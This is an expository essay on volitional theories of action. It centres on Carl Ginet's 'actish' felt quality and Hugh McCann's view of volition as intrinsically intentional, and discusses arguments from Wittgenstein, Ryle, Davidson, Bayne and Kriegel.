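# Volitions as simple mental acts: Ginet's actish quality and McCann's intrinsic intentionality

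## Actions, happenings and the idea of a volition

The philosophy of action studies how doing something differs from having something happen to one. On one old view, every bodily action starts with a volition, which is a mental act of willing, here and now, to exert or move one's body in a certain way. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume all held roughly this view. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked it in the mid-twentieth century. The American philosophers Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann later defended it in an unusual form. They hold that a volition is an action because of what it is in itself, regardless of whether or how it was caused.

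### What is left over

The modern debate usually starts from a question in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein asked what remains if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. It seems that something must remain, because her arm can also go up without her raising it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the examples of a muscle spasm and of another person lifting one's wrist. On film, the spasm and the raising might look the same. So most readers have taken Wittgenstein to be asking what turns a movement into an action, and have proposed a volition or an intention.

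Wittgenstein probably was not looking for an ingredient. His question follows a run of remarks in which he considers candidates and finds fault with them. Willing is not wishing, because someone who raises her arm has not been wishing that it might go up. Nor is it a tool that she uses to set the arm moving. Straight after the question he wonders, in double brackets, whether the sensations in the muscles and joints are the willing, but he does not answer. He offers only the modest suggestion that voluntary movement goes with an absence of surprise. Nobody who raises an arm remarks "See, my arm is going up!" Stewart Candlish, in *Das Wollen ist auch nur eine Erfahrung*, complains that philosophers have picked lines from these remarks instead of reading them, and that they have taken the subtraction question out of context more often than any other. The ingredient reading also assumes that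 one can explain action by assembling it from simpler parts. According to *Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a number of philosophers think that any such project is bound to fail.

The contrast between doing and happening does not depend on limbs, though. Antonia Peacocke, in *Mental Action*, sets adding 67 and 78, or recalling one's last birthday party, beside "hearing" the same song over and over in imagination and forgetting to do the dishes. A person can do the first two on purpose. The last two tend simply to befall her. No part of the body need move in any of the four, so whatever separates doing from happening in these cases cannot be a fact about bodily movement. (The verb "do" is a poor guide here. People who cough or blush have in some thin sense done something, and they are usually quite passive.)

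### Basic action, and the arm that stays where it is

People do most things by doing other things. John Wilkes Booth assassinated Abraham Lincoln by shooting him, shot him by pulling a trigger, and pulled the trigger by moving a finger. The chain has to stop somewhere, or Booth would have needed to finish an endless series of actions before he could perform any. Philosophers call the action at the end of the chain a basic action, one that the agent performs without using another action as a means to it.

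Moving the finger looks like a natural stopping place, and Donald Davidson, whose essays set the terms for much later work on action, stopped there. On his view, people never do more than move their bodies, and the rest is up to nature. McCann looks for a more basic action behind the movement. John Duncan's review of *The Works of Agency* (2002) reconstructs the argument with Booth as the example. Suppose something had unexpectedly bound Booth's trigger finger, so that it stayed put when he squeezed. He would notice that he had still made the physical exertion by which he would ordinarily have moved the finger. The exertion therefore has a better claim to be basic than the movement. But paralysis can prevent the exertion too. McCann examined reports of paralysed people in test situations and concluded that they do will to exert their muscles, although nothing follows from the willing. He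 therefore takes willing to be the basic action.

The best-known case of this sort goes back to the psychologist William James's *Principles of Psychology* (1890). A man who has no feeling in one arm closes his eyes, and someone holds the arm still without his knowing. He is then asked to raise it. He does whatever he normally does to raise his arm, no sensation corrects him, and he may well believe that the arm has gone up. It would be odd to say that he did nothing, since he plainly differs from a man who heard the request and ignored it. He tried to raise his arm, or willed to.

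So far this observation is only about failure. Showing that every bodily action involves a volition requires a further step, and the argument depends mostly on that step. This occasion seems no different to the man from one on which his arm is free. The argument is that if he wills when his arm stays still, he also wills when it goes up as usual, and the arm's going up is a further event.

One can object that two occasions may be impossible to tell apart from the inside and still have no inner act in common. Wittgenstein describes a man in a laboratory, under an electric current and with his eyes shut, who says that he is moving his arm up and down while the arm lies still. We are tempted to say that he has the special feeling of making that movement. Wittgenstein then invites the reader to move an arm, eyes shut, and to try believing that the arm is at rest and that there are only some queer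 feelings in the muscles and joints. This is very hard to do, presumably because we do not experience success as the failed case with a movement added. He also remarks that when he raises his arm he does not usually try to raise it. A defender of volitions can fairly reply that people mention trying mostly when they expect difficulty, which shows when the word is worth using rather than when trying occurs.

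A second, deeper doubt is whether what the man did, if he did something, was a special kind of mental act. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Action* suggests that "trying to move one's arm" describes whatever the person did by its goal, without specifying what sort of thing it was. It might have been a contraction of muscles or, in the paralysed person, only activity in certain neural systems. The restrained arm is good evidence that agency can occur without movement, but it does not by itself show what that agency consists in.

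At this point believers in volitions have usually appealed to awareness. H. A. Prichard, in *Acting, Willing, Desiring*, held that when we think of ourselves as having moved a hand, we are thinking of a mental activity whose nature we were dimly aware of at the time and can become more clearly aware of by reflecting. Ryle objected to the idea that behind each visible action is a private item that only the agent can inspect. On a milder version of Prichard's thought, if "volition" names the conscious side of acting, then, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agents' experience and knowledge*, it is part of everyone's experience and is not an invention of philosophers.

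### Wanting, deciding, intending, willing, trying

Volition is easy to confuse with several related notions, and an ordinary example helps to distinguish them. Ruth is sitting by a window in a stuffy lecture room and wants fresh air. She may want it for an hour without moving, especially since she also wants not to disturb the speaker. Desires can conflict, and having one does not settle what a person will do.

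Then Ruth decides to open the window at the next pause. Her decision is a momentary mental act by which she forms an intention. For ten minutes she follows the lecture without thinking about the window, but she still intends to open it. When the pause comes, she puts her hand under the frame and pushes. In pushing, she wills the exertion of her arm at that moment, and this willing is the volition. The frame has swollen and won't move. She is now trying to open the window, and she keeps trying until it opens or she sits down again.

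Robert Audi, in *Volition, Intention, and Responsibility* (1994), explains why one might posit volitions in addition to beliefs, desires and intentions. These are standing states that, like the brittleness of glass, can be present indefinitely without any effect. Some event has to trigger them, and a volition could be that event. Audi is discussing the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who identified volitions with the last and most specific kind of intention, whose objects are simple bodily motions. Audi thinks this stretches the word. Forming an intention is an event, but intending something is a state, not something that happens.

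Audi suggests treating volition as a kind of trying instead. Trying is an event, and a person can try to do something she thinks she will very probably fail to do, where it sounds wrong to say that she intends to do it. Many writers on volition use "trying" in this way. But "trying" and "volition" refer to different things when the goal lies beyond the body. Ruth's trying to open the window includes pushing and perhaps bracing her feet, whereas her volition is only the willing of the exertion. If she is only trying to exert her arm, there may be no difference between her trying and her volition.

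Decision and volition are more alike, since both are mental acts and both are candidates for being basic. But Ruth's decision settled what she would do later, whereas her volition was directed at her arm at that moment. She could have had the decision without the volition, if the speaker had never paused. People also often have a volition without a prior decision. When a fly lands on her notes, Ruth brushes it away without having planned to. Her intention about the window was a prior intention, one she had before the act that carried it out. She seems to have had no prior intention to brush away the fly.

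### Causal and noncausal theories

According to the causal theory of action, Ruth's pushing at the window is an action because her mental states caused it in the right way. Her desire for air and her belief about the window caused an intention, and the intention caused her arm to move. Davidson gave the modern theory its main argument in 1963. Suppose Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut. He also wants a cream soda and believes that the barber sells it, but that is not why he goes. Either desire would make sense of the trip. Davidson argued that the desire for a haircut can be Larry's actual reason only if it caused him to go and the other desire did not. The theory is probably still the most widely accepted one, but explaining what counts as "the right way" remains difficult. Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening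 his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that satisfies the desire, yet the loosening happened to him and was not something he did on purpose.

On a noncausal theory, an event can be an action without having any particular cause and without one part of it causing another. This claim concerns basic acts, such as volitions. Noncausal theorists agree that raising an arm involves causation, because they take it to consist in a volition's causing the arm to move. *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* (2000), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that some of them also require a free action to have no cause at all, while others allow it causes that do not determine it. These further conditions concern what makes an action free. Critics object that without causation, it is unclear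 what an agent's active control over her action amounts to. They add that noncausal theorists need another way to distinguish the reason an agent acted on from one she had but did not act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes noncausal theories as widely rejected.

A philosopher can believe in volitions and still hold a thoroughly causal theory of action, as Moore does. But suppose a volitionist explains action by the rule that an event is an action if and only if a volition causes it. Ryle made the problem with this rule famous. If the volition is itself an action, an earlier volition must have caused it, and a still earlier one must have caused that, without end. If it is not an action, the whole performance starts from something that merely happened in the agent, and it is unclear how the agent did anything. The regress stops if a volition's status as an action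 depends on nothing before it. Ginet and McCann hold this view, so they must find some feature of the volition itself that makes it an action.

### Intrinsic and phenomenal features

An intrinsic property of an event is one that it has in itself, whatever its causes and effects. The redness of a sunburn is intrinsic to it, but the burn counts as sunburn only if exposure to the sun caused it. A lamp could redden someone's skin in exactly the same way, and that would not be sunburn. For a causal theorist, whether an event is an action likewise depends on what caused it. Ginet and McCann hold that being an action is an intrinsic property, at least for basic acts.

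A phenomenal property is a matter of what an experience is like for the person who has it, such as the smell of coffee or the sting of a burn. An intrinsic property need not be phenomenal. The way a stab of pain feels is phenomenal and, on the usual view, intrinsic to the pain. The pain's duration is also intrinsic to it, but is not a matter of how anything feels. So someone could hold that volitions have an intrinsic mark without holding that the mark is a feeling.

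Ginet set out his account in *Voluntary Exertion of the Body* (1986) and then in *On Action*. Ginet (1990) places a "simple" mental action at the core of every action and identifies it by its felt "actish" quality, meaning that it seems to the subject as if she makes the event happen. McCann argued in 1974 that volition is the one basic mental action needed to explain how any other action is possible. He wrote on intrinsic intentionality in 1986 and defended a volitional theory at length in *The Works of Agency* (McCann 1998), which collects twenty-five years of his essays. He identifies a volition as something that, by its own nature, its subject means to be doing, and his description does not mention feeling.

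## Ginet's simple mental acts and the larger actions built on them

In *The Nature of Action*, the opening chapter of *On Action*, Ginet lists actions as different as slicing a melon, pressing keys on a keyboard, mentally saying a word and mentally rotating a visual image, all of which his theory is meant to cover. He holds that each of these either is a simple mental act or starts with one, unlike a faint, a sneeze or an unbidden thought.

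### What makes an act simple

In a passage reproduced on the website Information Philosopher, Ginet defines a simple mental event as one that "does not consist of one mental event causing others". If such an event also has the felt "actish" quality, it is a simple mental act.

Someone who tries to remember a name and succeeds has done something mental on purpose. But her trying presumably caused her remembering, as Brian O'Shaughnessy points out in an essay that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes. Her recalling the name therefore consists of one mental event causing another, so it is not simple by Ginet's definition, although her trying may be.

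A simple act need not be brief. If Ruth leans on a heavy door for half a minute, her willing lasts as long as her push. A simple act can also have content. Ginet (2005), in *Volition*, compares volition with deciding. A decision to raise one's arm is in itself a decision to do that, whatever comes of it, and a volition to exert a certain force is likewise in itself a volition to exert that force. A simple act can also be caused. Ginet (1997), in *Freedom, Responsibility, and Agency*, holds that a person determines a simple mental event when it has the actish quality and earlier events do not determine it. A volition that had the actish quality but was determined by earlier events would still be a simple mental act, but on his view it would not be free.

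People cannot always tell by reflection whether an act is simple. When someone rotates an image of a chair in her mind, the chair's appearance at one angle may help to cause its appearance at the next. If so, the rotation is a chain of mental events. The same question could arise about volition if psychologists found that willing to push goes through stages. Ginet could reply that stages in the brain count only if they are mental events. That seems fair, but then whether a volition is simple depends partly on where one draws the line between the mental and the merely neural.

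### Opening a door

Suppose Ruth leaves a room by pushing the door open. On Ginet's account, her action begins with a volition to exert a certain force in a certain direction with her arm and hand. The volition is itself an action, and it would be one even if her arm were paralysed and nothing followed.

The volition then causes her arm and hand to exert such a force. The volition and this effect together make up a complex action, her voluntarily pushing with her arm. Ginet uses "voluntary" only as the opposite of "involuntary". In *Voluntary Exertion of the Body* he explains that a voluntary exertion occurs in the way exertions do when people experience them as directly under their control. It need not be deliberate, free or even intentional.

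Finally, the force causes the door to open, and adding this effect gives the action of opening the door. The door's opening is the last part of something Ruth does, not itself something she does. If the door then knocks over a bicycle outside, adding that effect gives her action of knocking over a bicycle, which she did not mean to do.

The second step is the most disputed. *Volition* justifies dividing the push in two on the ground that Ruth's arm could have exerted exactly the same force, through the same muscle contractions, without her voluntarily exerting it. So the arm's exertion is only part of her pushing, and Ginet takes the rest to be a mental act that causes it. Frederick Adams and Alfred Mele hold instead that trying to push, when it succeeds, is the pushing. An intention starts it, and no mental part of the action causes the rest. On their view, Ruth's trying is a very different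 kind of event depending on whether her arm works. A defender of volitions could appeal to the restrained arm again, but that argument is no stronger here.

Ruth makes the door open by pushing, and she makes her arm push by willing. If she had to do something else to make her volition occur, Ryle's regress would begin. In the passage on Information Philosopher, Ginet replies that a person makes her own free simple acts occur just by being their subject, without causing them.

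In *On Action*, Ginet holds that some larger actions include more than effects. He describes a woman who votes against a proposal by raising her hand just after the chair has asked for those opposed. Her volition caused neither the chair's question nor the convention that a raised hand counts as a vote, but Ginet treats both as parts of her action because they were already in place and her raising her hand completed the whole. This probably includes too much in the action. He also says that jumping further than one ever has before includes one's previous jumps, but it would be strange to conclude that a woman's record jump this morning began in her childhood. Her previous jumps can make this one a record without being parts of it.

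The case for counting effects as part of an action is better. Booth shot Lincoln on the evening of 14 April 1865, and Lincoln died the next morning. If Booth's only action was moving his finger, as Davidson's view implies, then Booth had finished killing Lincoln while Lincoln was still alive. On Ginet's view the killing includes the death, so it was not complete until the morning. This also implies that Booth was in some sense still killing Lincoln as he rode away through Maryland. Ginet regards the question of how many actions Booth performed as merely verbal. His theory of what makes something an action does not depend on the answer, provided that a simple mental act is at the core of each.

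### What a person wills, and when

Ruth intends to leave the room, but according to Ginet's *Volition*, she wills at each moment only to exert force with some part of her body at that moment. She does not will to move, because a movement takes time, whereas the force she exerts has a strength and a direction at every instant. One advantage is that the theory covers someone holding a door shut against the wind, who exerts force throughout but may not move.

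In Ginet's formula for the content of a volition, Ruth wills that this very willing cause a certain part of her body to exert force of degree F in direction D, where F and D are ranges. When she begins to move a lever, a precision instrument might show slight variations in the force that could all fit what she willed. Ginet thinks that gaining finer control of one's body consists at least partly in becoming able to will within narrower ranges. A practised violinist, for example, can presumably will a more exact pressure on the bow than a beginner.

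The formula mentions the willing itself because Ruth wills to exert force with her arm, which is more than willing that her arm exert force. If an electrode stimulated her muscles at the right moment and blocked the effect of her volition, her arm would push just as hard, but what she willed would not have happened. The formula seems demanding, since a toddler can push a door but probably has no thought about her own willing and its effects. Ginet claims only that he could express the content of his own volition in this form, so he may not require the toddler to be able to do so. But he then needs to explain how her volition can refer to itself.

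Intentions cover the longer stretches of time. Someone can decide all at once to swim another length of the pool, but she cannot will all the strokes at once, any more than she can swim them at once. She intends her body to take a certain course over the next few moments. Guided by that intention and by what she perceives, she wills at each point the force that will keep the movement on course. Ginet compares this to steering with a wheel rather than pressing buttons that set off ready-made patterns of movement. Jennifer Hornsby's "tryings" play a similar causal role, but she allows a person to try at a single moment to perform a whole sequence of exertions, or to open a door. Her account is closer to ordinary speech, though Ginet's makes it easier to see what Ruth is doing when the door sticks halfway and she pushes a little harder.

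It follows that a volition changes continuously for as long as the movement lasts. But it also causes the exertion, and nerve signals take a few hundredths of a second to travel from the brain to the hand. The force that Ruth wills to exert now must therefore come slightly later, and Ginet's "immediate present" presumably has to include that delay.

Ginet thinks that someone can will an exertion that she neither wants nor intends. Suppose a woman is sure that her arm is paralysed, and she tries to exert it to find out what it is like to will without effect. She has no desire that her arm exert force and, being sure that it can't, no intention to exert it. If she is wrong about the paralysis, the arm does exert force, and she has exerted it voluntarily but not intentionally. Ginet mentions a minor difference from McCann here, since for McCann willing to exert entails intending to exert. One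 might add that the woman does want to will. Ginet can accept this, since her wish is directed at the volition and the volition is directed at the exertion.

### Willing and feeling one's muscles

According to *Volition*, the ordinary experience of pushing has two parts. Ruth perceives her arm's exertion directly, without looking at the arm or feeling it with her other hand, and she also has a sense of making the exertion happen. Ginet identifies the volition with this sense of making it happen, which is part of the experience of pushing rather than an earlier event that sets the experience off. He rejects the idea, which Wittgenstein considered, that the willing might be the sensations in the muscles and joints.

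Ginet argues for the division by pointing out that each part can occur alone. Ruth's arm might thrust upward and feel exactly as it does when she thrusts it, while she experiences the thrust as something that merely happens to her. Or her arm might feel paralysed and anaesthetised, so that it seems to her that she is pushing upward even though she cannot feel the arm pushing. Ginet says that both experiences occasionally occur, and he describes how one could produce them. To get willing without feeling, one would block the nerve signals by which a person perceives her exertion and leave intact those by which she makes it. One could produce feeling without willing by giving a person who was not trying to do anything the perceptual input she receives when she exerts herself. The knee reflex comes close to feeling without willing, since a patient feels her lower leg kick when the doctor taps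 below the kneecap but has no sense of determining the kick.

These cases are good evidence that feeling an exertion is neither sufficient nor necessary for willing one, but weaker evidence about what willing is. Ginet admits that the sense of making an exertion happen is easier to notice when it is absent than when it is present. An opponent could suggest that there is nothing to notice in the ordinary case, and that the involuntary thrust contains something extra, such as surprise. The numb arm is harder to explain this way, because even without the feeling of exertion, a woman who is trying to push differs from one who is not. The opponent would have to say that the difference lies in her belief that she is pushing, or in something she is not conscious of.

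### Saying a word in one's mind

Not all simple mental acts are volitions. Ginet's example is mentally saying "Shucks!", and he points out in *Voluntary Exertion of the Body* that our lives are filled with such acts, including saying things silently and forming images. These acts may affect the body, as when someone becomes sexually aroused by forming images, but no bodily event is part of the act itself.

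Such acts can also be the core of larger actions. Ginet imagines a person whose brain has been wired to a door so that she can open it by mentally saying "Open sesame!" She does not exert her body, so she needs no volition. She still opens the door, and her action has the same general structure as Ruth's, a simple mental act with effects that include the door's opening. This is why Ginet does not define action as volition plus its effects. Volitions matter so much to him because most actions we have occasion to think about involve exerting the body.

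According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, O'Shaughnessy holds that when someone talks to herself silently, her willing is her acting, and there is no separate event, such as an inner word, that the willing produces. The reviewer raises a related puzzle. A representation of a bodily movement can come before the movement and cause it, but a representation of a thought can hardly cause the thinking in this way, because a person who already had in mind what she was going to think would in effect have thought it. This seems right for thoughts but less so for words. At five to twelve one can intend to say "Shucks!" silently at noon without thereby saying it. So a prior intention could cause inner speech, and the speech could still be simple in Ginet's sense, since the intention would come before it and not be part of it.

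### Practised movements and things left undone

Some movements seem to run by themselves rather than being steered from moment to moment. *Volition* compares trying an unfamiliar dance movement with walking along on a fine day. The dancer attends closely to what she is doing with her leg, while the walker hardly notices that she is exerting hers. But Ginet thinks that if the walker had taken a much longer step, her experience would have been correspondingly different, even if she was paying no attention to it. He accepts that in familiar, practised movements a mental trigger may set off a whole sequence of exertions. The volitions would then be part of what the trigger sets off, so a pianist would still will each exertion in a fast run.

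This keeps the theory general, but it is hard to see how the pianist could check it. Ginet treats typing a five-letter word as an aggregate of five actions, one for each letter. That plausibly describes a beginner, but a fluent typist may type the word in under a second and be unable to say which fingers she used. We then infer from the theory that she willed five separate exertions, and reflection on her experience may not support this.

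Ginet sets omissions aside in a footnote on the first page of *On Action*, as not being actions in the sense that interests him. Clarke, in *Negative Agency*, thinks a comprehensive theory of agency should include them, because a person can refrain from something for a reason and can be morally responsible for failing to do something. His examples are refraining from reaching for a chocolate and omitting to turn out the lights on leaving. Ginet's theory can accommodate refraining from the chocolate when it involves a decision or an effort, since either could be a simple mental act. But someone may also leave the chocolate alone for a good reason just by carrying on with her conversation. Omitting to turn out the lights need not involve any mental act. If Ruth forgets the lights in the lecture room, she may be to blame for leaving them on, even though she never willed anything about them.

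## The felt quality that marks an act, according to Ginet

Ginet distinguishes simple mental acts from other simple mental events by how they feel. A twinge of toothache or a word that drifts into someone's mind may be simple in his sense, but neither is an act.

### The criterion

In a passage on the Information Philosopher website, Ginet writes that a simple mental event counts as an action "if and only if it has a certain intrinsic phenomenal quality", which he calls "actish". The site gives no source, but the passage probably comes from *Freedom, Responsibility, and Agency*, where Ginet uses the same term when defending his view against Timothy O'Connor.

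Under Ginet's criterion, a simple mental event is an action if it has the actish quality, whatever caused it. Otherwise it merely happens to its subject, even if she wanted it and it suits her purposes. The criterion does not apply to events outside the mind, such as the opening of a door.

Ginet describes the quality in slightly different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says in *On Action* that it seems to the agent as if she is directly producing the event, making it happen or determining it. In the fuller passage on Information Philosopher, a volition does not seem to its subject to occur unbidden, and it is as if she determines that it will happen "just when and as it does". When a word comes to her unbidden, its timing does not seem to be up to her.

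Ginet seems to treat the actish quality as part of the volition itself, as painfulness is part of a pain, rather than as a separate signal that could occur without a volition. Bayne (2008), in *The Phenomenology of Agency*, a survey of work on what it is like to act, draws a similar contrast for trying. If an experience of trying only describes the trying, a person could in principle seem to herself to be trying when she is not, which would be impossible if the experience were the trying itself. Ginet's criterion likewise implies that any event that feels actish must be a simple act.

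When Ruth pushes at the window, her arm's exertion seems to her to come from her willing. Ginet means this literally, because he thinks volitions cause exertions, and the impression is false if someone is secretly holding her arm. Her willing also seems to be something she makes occur, and this second impression is the actish quality. When she silently says "Shucks!" there is no exertion, so only the second impression remains.

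### "As if"

Ginet borrows this description from agent causation, the view that a person herself causes her acts, and that this is more than some event or state in her causing them. He does not believe in agent causation. One of his objections is that a substance cannot explain why an event happens when it does. Ruth sat in the lecture room for the whole hour. If Ruth herself, and no change in her, caused her to will the push at half past, then nothing about the cause explains why she did not will it at twenty past. *Is Agent Causation Possible?* (McKay 2022) traces this objection to the British philosopher C. D. Broad and replies that it is a mistake to demand an explanation of why a free act occurred at one time rather than another. Ginet's own theory does not explain the timing either, since Ruth was also the subject of her mental life for the whole hour. He can answer that only a cause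 has to explain timing, and that he has not posited one.

On Ginet's view, then, Ruth never causes her volition in the way agent-causal theorists describe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he stresses that his description of the quality is a metaphor, and that the experience does not literally represent the agent as bringing the event about. Similarly, a patient can say that a stabbing pain feels as if someone were driving in a knife without believing that there is a knife.

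Without the "as if" in Ginet's description, the experience would represent agent causation, and by his own lights it would be false every time anyone acted. Bayne calls this deep error, in which an experience misrepresents things even when everything is working normally, as some philosophers think colour vision does. An action would then be an event about which its subject is under a particular illusion. That view of agency is possible but strange, and Ginet does not endorse it.

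Other philosophers describe the experience without the "as if". In *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, Horgan asks whether people really are the kind of agents they experience themselves to be. He sees a preliminary case that the experience could be accurate only if people had a kind of control quite different from having mental states that cause their behaviour. Clarke's *Agent Causation and the Phenomenology of Agency* quotes him as saying that a person's behaviour appears to her as caused by herself and does not appear to her as caused by her mental states. Horgan calls this "self-as-source" experience and considers the sense that she could do otherwise an essential part of it. He eventually argues that such experience can be accurate even if mental states do cause behaviour. But he still treats the experience as something that can be accurate or inaccurate, unlike Ginet's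 metaphor.

Clarke thinks the conflict with causal theories is only apparent. When water dissolves sugar, its doing so may consist in an event, the water's coming into contact with the sugar. Someone can watch the sugar dissolve without taking any view on this. Similarly, Ruth may experience herself as the cause of what she does without experiencing her causing as something more than causation by events in her. Clarke suspects that very few people have the concept of causation by an agent that does not consist in anything further. He finds it incredible that an experience could distinguish such causation from causation by events without drawing on that concept.

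This seems right, but it does not help Ginet much. If Ruth's intention caused her volition, then in a sense Ruth caused it, and her experience of herself as its cause could be accurate. But Ginet allows that a volition may have no cause at all. In that case Ruth did not cause it in any sense, and even the undemanding experience Clarke describes would be inaccurate.

The experience might represent making without representing causing, but Ginet's explanation would then be circular. Clarke notes that Martine Nida-Rümelin once wrote that people experience themselves as causing what they do, and later retreated to saying that they experience themselves as bringing it about. Ginet holds that a person makes her own free simple acts occur, in a noncausal sense, just by being their subject. But Ruth is also the subject of her headaches, and she does not make those occur, so being the subject of an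 event amounts to making it occur only if the event is an act. And according to Ginet, an event is an act because it seems to be of the subject's making. The experience could also still be mistaken, because if earlier events determined Ruth's volition, then on Ginet's view she did not determine it, although it would have felt to her exactly as if she did.

Ginet's position is most stable if the quality has no content at all and the "as if" is only a way of pointing to it. Bayne mentions a "raw feels" account of this kind, though he knows of nobody who has defended it. He thinks the best case for it is the feeling of effort. We can ask whether a set of press-ups was successful, but it is less clear what it would mean for the feeling of effort to be accurate. Ginet could say the same of the actish quality. But the quality then has no obvious connection with acting. If a feeling does not represent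 Ruth as doing anything, it could have accompanied sneezes as far as its own nature goes. Ginet would have to base the connection on our finding the quality when we act and not finding it when we don't.

It is not clear that Ginet would accept that the actish quality is a raw feel. Bayne counts him among those with some sympathy for the view that people experience themselves as causes, and among those who think people experience a kind of freedom that determinism would rule out. A raw feel doesn't represent anything, but both of these views are about what the experience represents.

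### Effort, sensation, ownership and judgement

Bayne imagines someone who wakes at four in the morning to the smell of smoke. She stumbles to the door, strains against something leaning on it, gets into the corridor, and decides after a moment to go back for the only copy of her manuscript. She feels effort at the door, feels her arm moving, and has a sense of doing something, and her decision seems to be up to her. These experiences occur together so often that they are easy to confuse.

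Ruth's struggle with the swollen window took far more effort than brushing away the fly, but it was no more of an action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that talk of "exertion" can suggest that every bodily movement requires actual effort. Kriegel (2013), in *Understanding conative phenomenology*, thinks that in a sense it does, because trying always involves some effort, though often so little that we call the action effortless. He also discusses a description of the feeling of effort as one of force meeting resistance. That fits the window well, but it is hard to find any resistance when someone says "Shucks!" in her mind. If some minimal effort is present even there, it may be the same quality that Ginet describes.

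The quality is also different from proprioception, the sense by which people feel the position and movement of their own bodies. Ginet's cases of willing without feeling, and of feeling without willing, were meant to show this. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a person whose finger moves because someone else stimulates her nerves and makes her muscles contract. She would presumably feel the finger move, but she would lack the characteristic experience of agency. The difference is simpler to see in mental acts. Bayne remarks that deciding and concentrating may involve movements in the head, but we do not experience them as movements. *Mental Action and Self-Awareness* (2023) defends the related idea that people are aware of their mental acts in the same distinctive way as their bodily acts, and that this awareness is not a form of perception in either case.

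The actish quality is also different from the sense that one's body or thoughts are one's own. In the knee reflex, the patient feels that the leg is hers, but not that the kick is her doing. A thought can likewise feel like one's own without feeling like one's doing. Galen Strawson thinks that most thinking merely happens to people, but in a passage quoted in Seli's *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (2017), he insists that this does not make our thoughts any less ours.

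The quality is harder to separate from a judgement that one is, or was, in control. Bayne tries to separate them using two neurological disorders. A patient with an anarchic hand finds it taking food from a neighbour's plate, or undoing buttons he has just done up, and he typically says the hand has a will of its own. Patients with utilisation behaviour also cannot hold back actions that nearby objects prompt, and may put on several pairs of sunglasses at once, but they show no inclination to disown what they do. One patient had an anarchic left hand and utilisation behaviour with his right, and only the left hand troubled him. Bayne suggests that the two hands felt different to him. One could perhaps have convinced such a patient that he was the agent of both movements, or of neither, without changing how the hands felt, just as the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal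 to someone who knows they are the same length.

If this is correct, the feeling of acting is not a judgement. But it is partly conjecture because, as Bayne admits, detailed descriptions of what these patients experience are hard to find. A patient's complaint about his hand could express a judgement, perhaps one he inferred from not wanting his neighbour's food.

### A word said and a word that arrives

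Ginet's phrase "does not occur unbidden" suggests an argument from contrast. Ruth drops her pen and says "Shucks!" in her mind. A few minutes later the same word comes to her unbidden, in the same inner voice and at the same speed. The two occasions are different for her. The word can't explain the difference, and neither can bodily movement, since she didn't move either time. So the first event seems to have had a felt feature that the second lacked.

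Even if the second word surprised Ruth, the quality Ginet describes cannot be the absence of surprise, because an unbidden word need not be surprising. When a song is going round in her head, she knows which line comes next and is not surprised by it, but she still is not the one singing it.

Another alternative is Seli's view that a mental event feels like something one does at least partly because it matches a volition to bring it about. The word that Ruth says would match such a volition, unlike the one that just occurs to her. The two words could then be exactly alike in themselves, and she would be noticing that one of them matches the volition that came before it. This is a serious difficulty for Ginet, since he says that the quality is intrinsic. It would also mean that silently saying "Shucks!" is not a simple act, because a volition would cause the word.

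But this explanation cannot extend to volitions. Seli points out that conscious volitions also feel like things we do, and if each felt that way because it matched an earlier volition, the series would never end. He suggests that a volition feels agentive because we perceive, usually without being conscious of it, that it fits our beliefs and desires. This seems insufficient, because if Ruth is thirsty, an image of a glass of water may fit her desire perfectly and still come to her unbidden. So Ginet can maintain that, at least for volitions, the felt difference lies in the event itself. His view may be weaker for inner speech, though that is the easiest case to imagine.

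Ginet also needs the same quality to be present in saying words, forming images, deciding and willing to push. But the difference between making a decision and finding one's mind already made up might not be the same as the difference between a push and a spasm. Even if all these acts share one quality, it could be a sign that someone is acting without being what makes the event an action, which is why critics ask about a volition produced by stimulating someone's brain.

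### Whether there is such a feel

Kriegel agrees with Ginet that willing has a feel of its own. Building on the French philosopher Paul Ricœur, he compares the feeling of having decided to the charge in a battery. In his example, Aristide finds leftover chocolate cake after a party. Aristide would enjoy eating it, but he plans to lose ten pounds by April, and he decides to throw it out. The decision feels unfinished until he starts to carry it out, so the felt side of the will must include more than deciding.

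Kriegel argues that this further element cannot be acting itself, because most actions involve the body and the world, whereas an experience is entirely mental. He proposes trying instead. A brain in a vat with exactly his experiences would not be typing, but in one sense of the word it would be trying to type. He concludes that the felt side of the will consists only of deciding and trying, which excludes sensations of muscles contracting. Ricœur had also included consent, the acceptance of what one cannot change, but Kriegel thinks consent is either a special kind of decision or just a recognition of how things are, which does not belong to the will.

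Kriegel's account fits Ginet's less well in other ways. Kriegel holds that every trying presents itself as successful, much as a hallucination presents itself as seeing. When James's man tries to raise the arm that someone is holding, his experience is therefore inaccurate, so it has the kind of content that Ginet's metaphor was supposed to avoid. Deciding and trying also seem to feel different, the first like being charged and the second like the discharge, and Aristide might not recognise a single actish quality in both. The best candidate for a common element may be the dim awareness of oneself as the one who decides, which Kriegel finds in deciding. Something like this could explain the "I" in "as if I make it occur" without mentioning causes. Kriegel leaves open whether this awareness is a kind of thinking or a kind of deciding.

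Strawson's introspective reports are different. In the 2003 essay that Seli discusses, Strawson observes that thoughts constantly impinge on him. For example, he wants some coffee and finds himself wondering where the filter papers are. Most people would probably say the same about such thoughts, but Strawson makes a similar claim about deliberate thinking. He can set his mind to a problem and keep his attention on it, but after that he waits for something to come. Even when he tries to imagine something, he says, at some moment he gives up control and the image arrives.

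Ginet can accept much of this. Strawson still counts volition, and the work of preparing one's mind, as things that we do and that feel like things we do. Nor does Ginet consider solving a problem in this way a simple act, any more than trying to remember a name and succeeding. Mental images are harder to fit into his view. Forming one seems to be as much an act as saying a word in one's mind, but if Strawson is right about imagination, the active part is over before the image appears.

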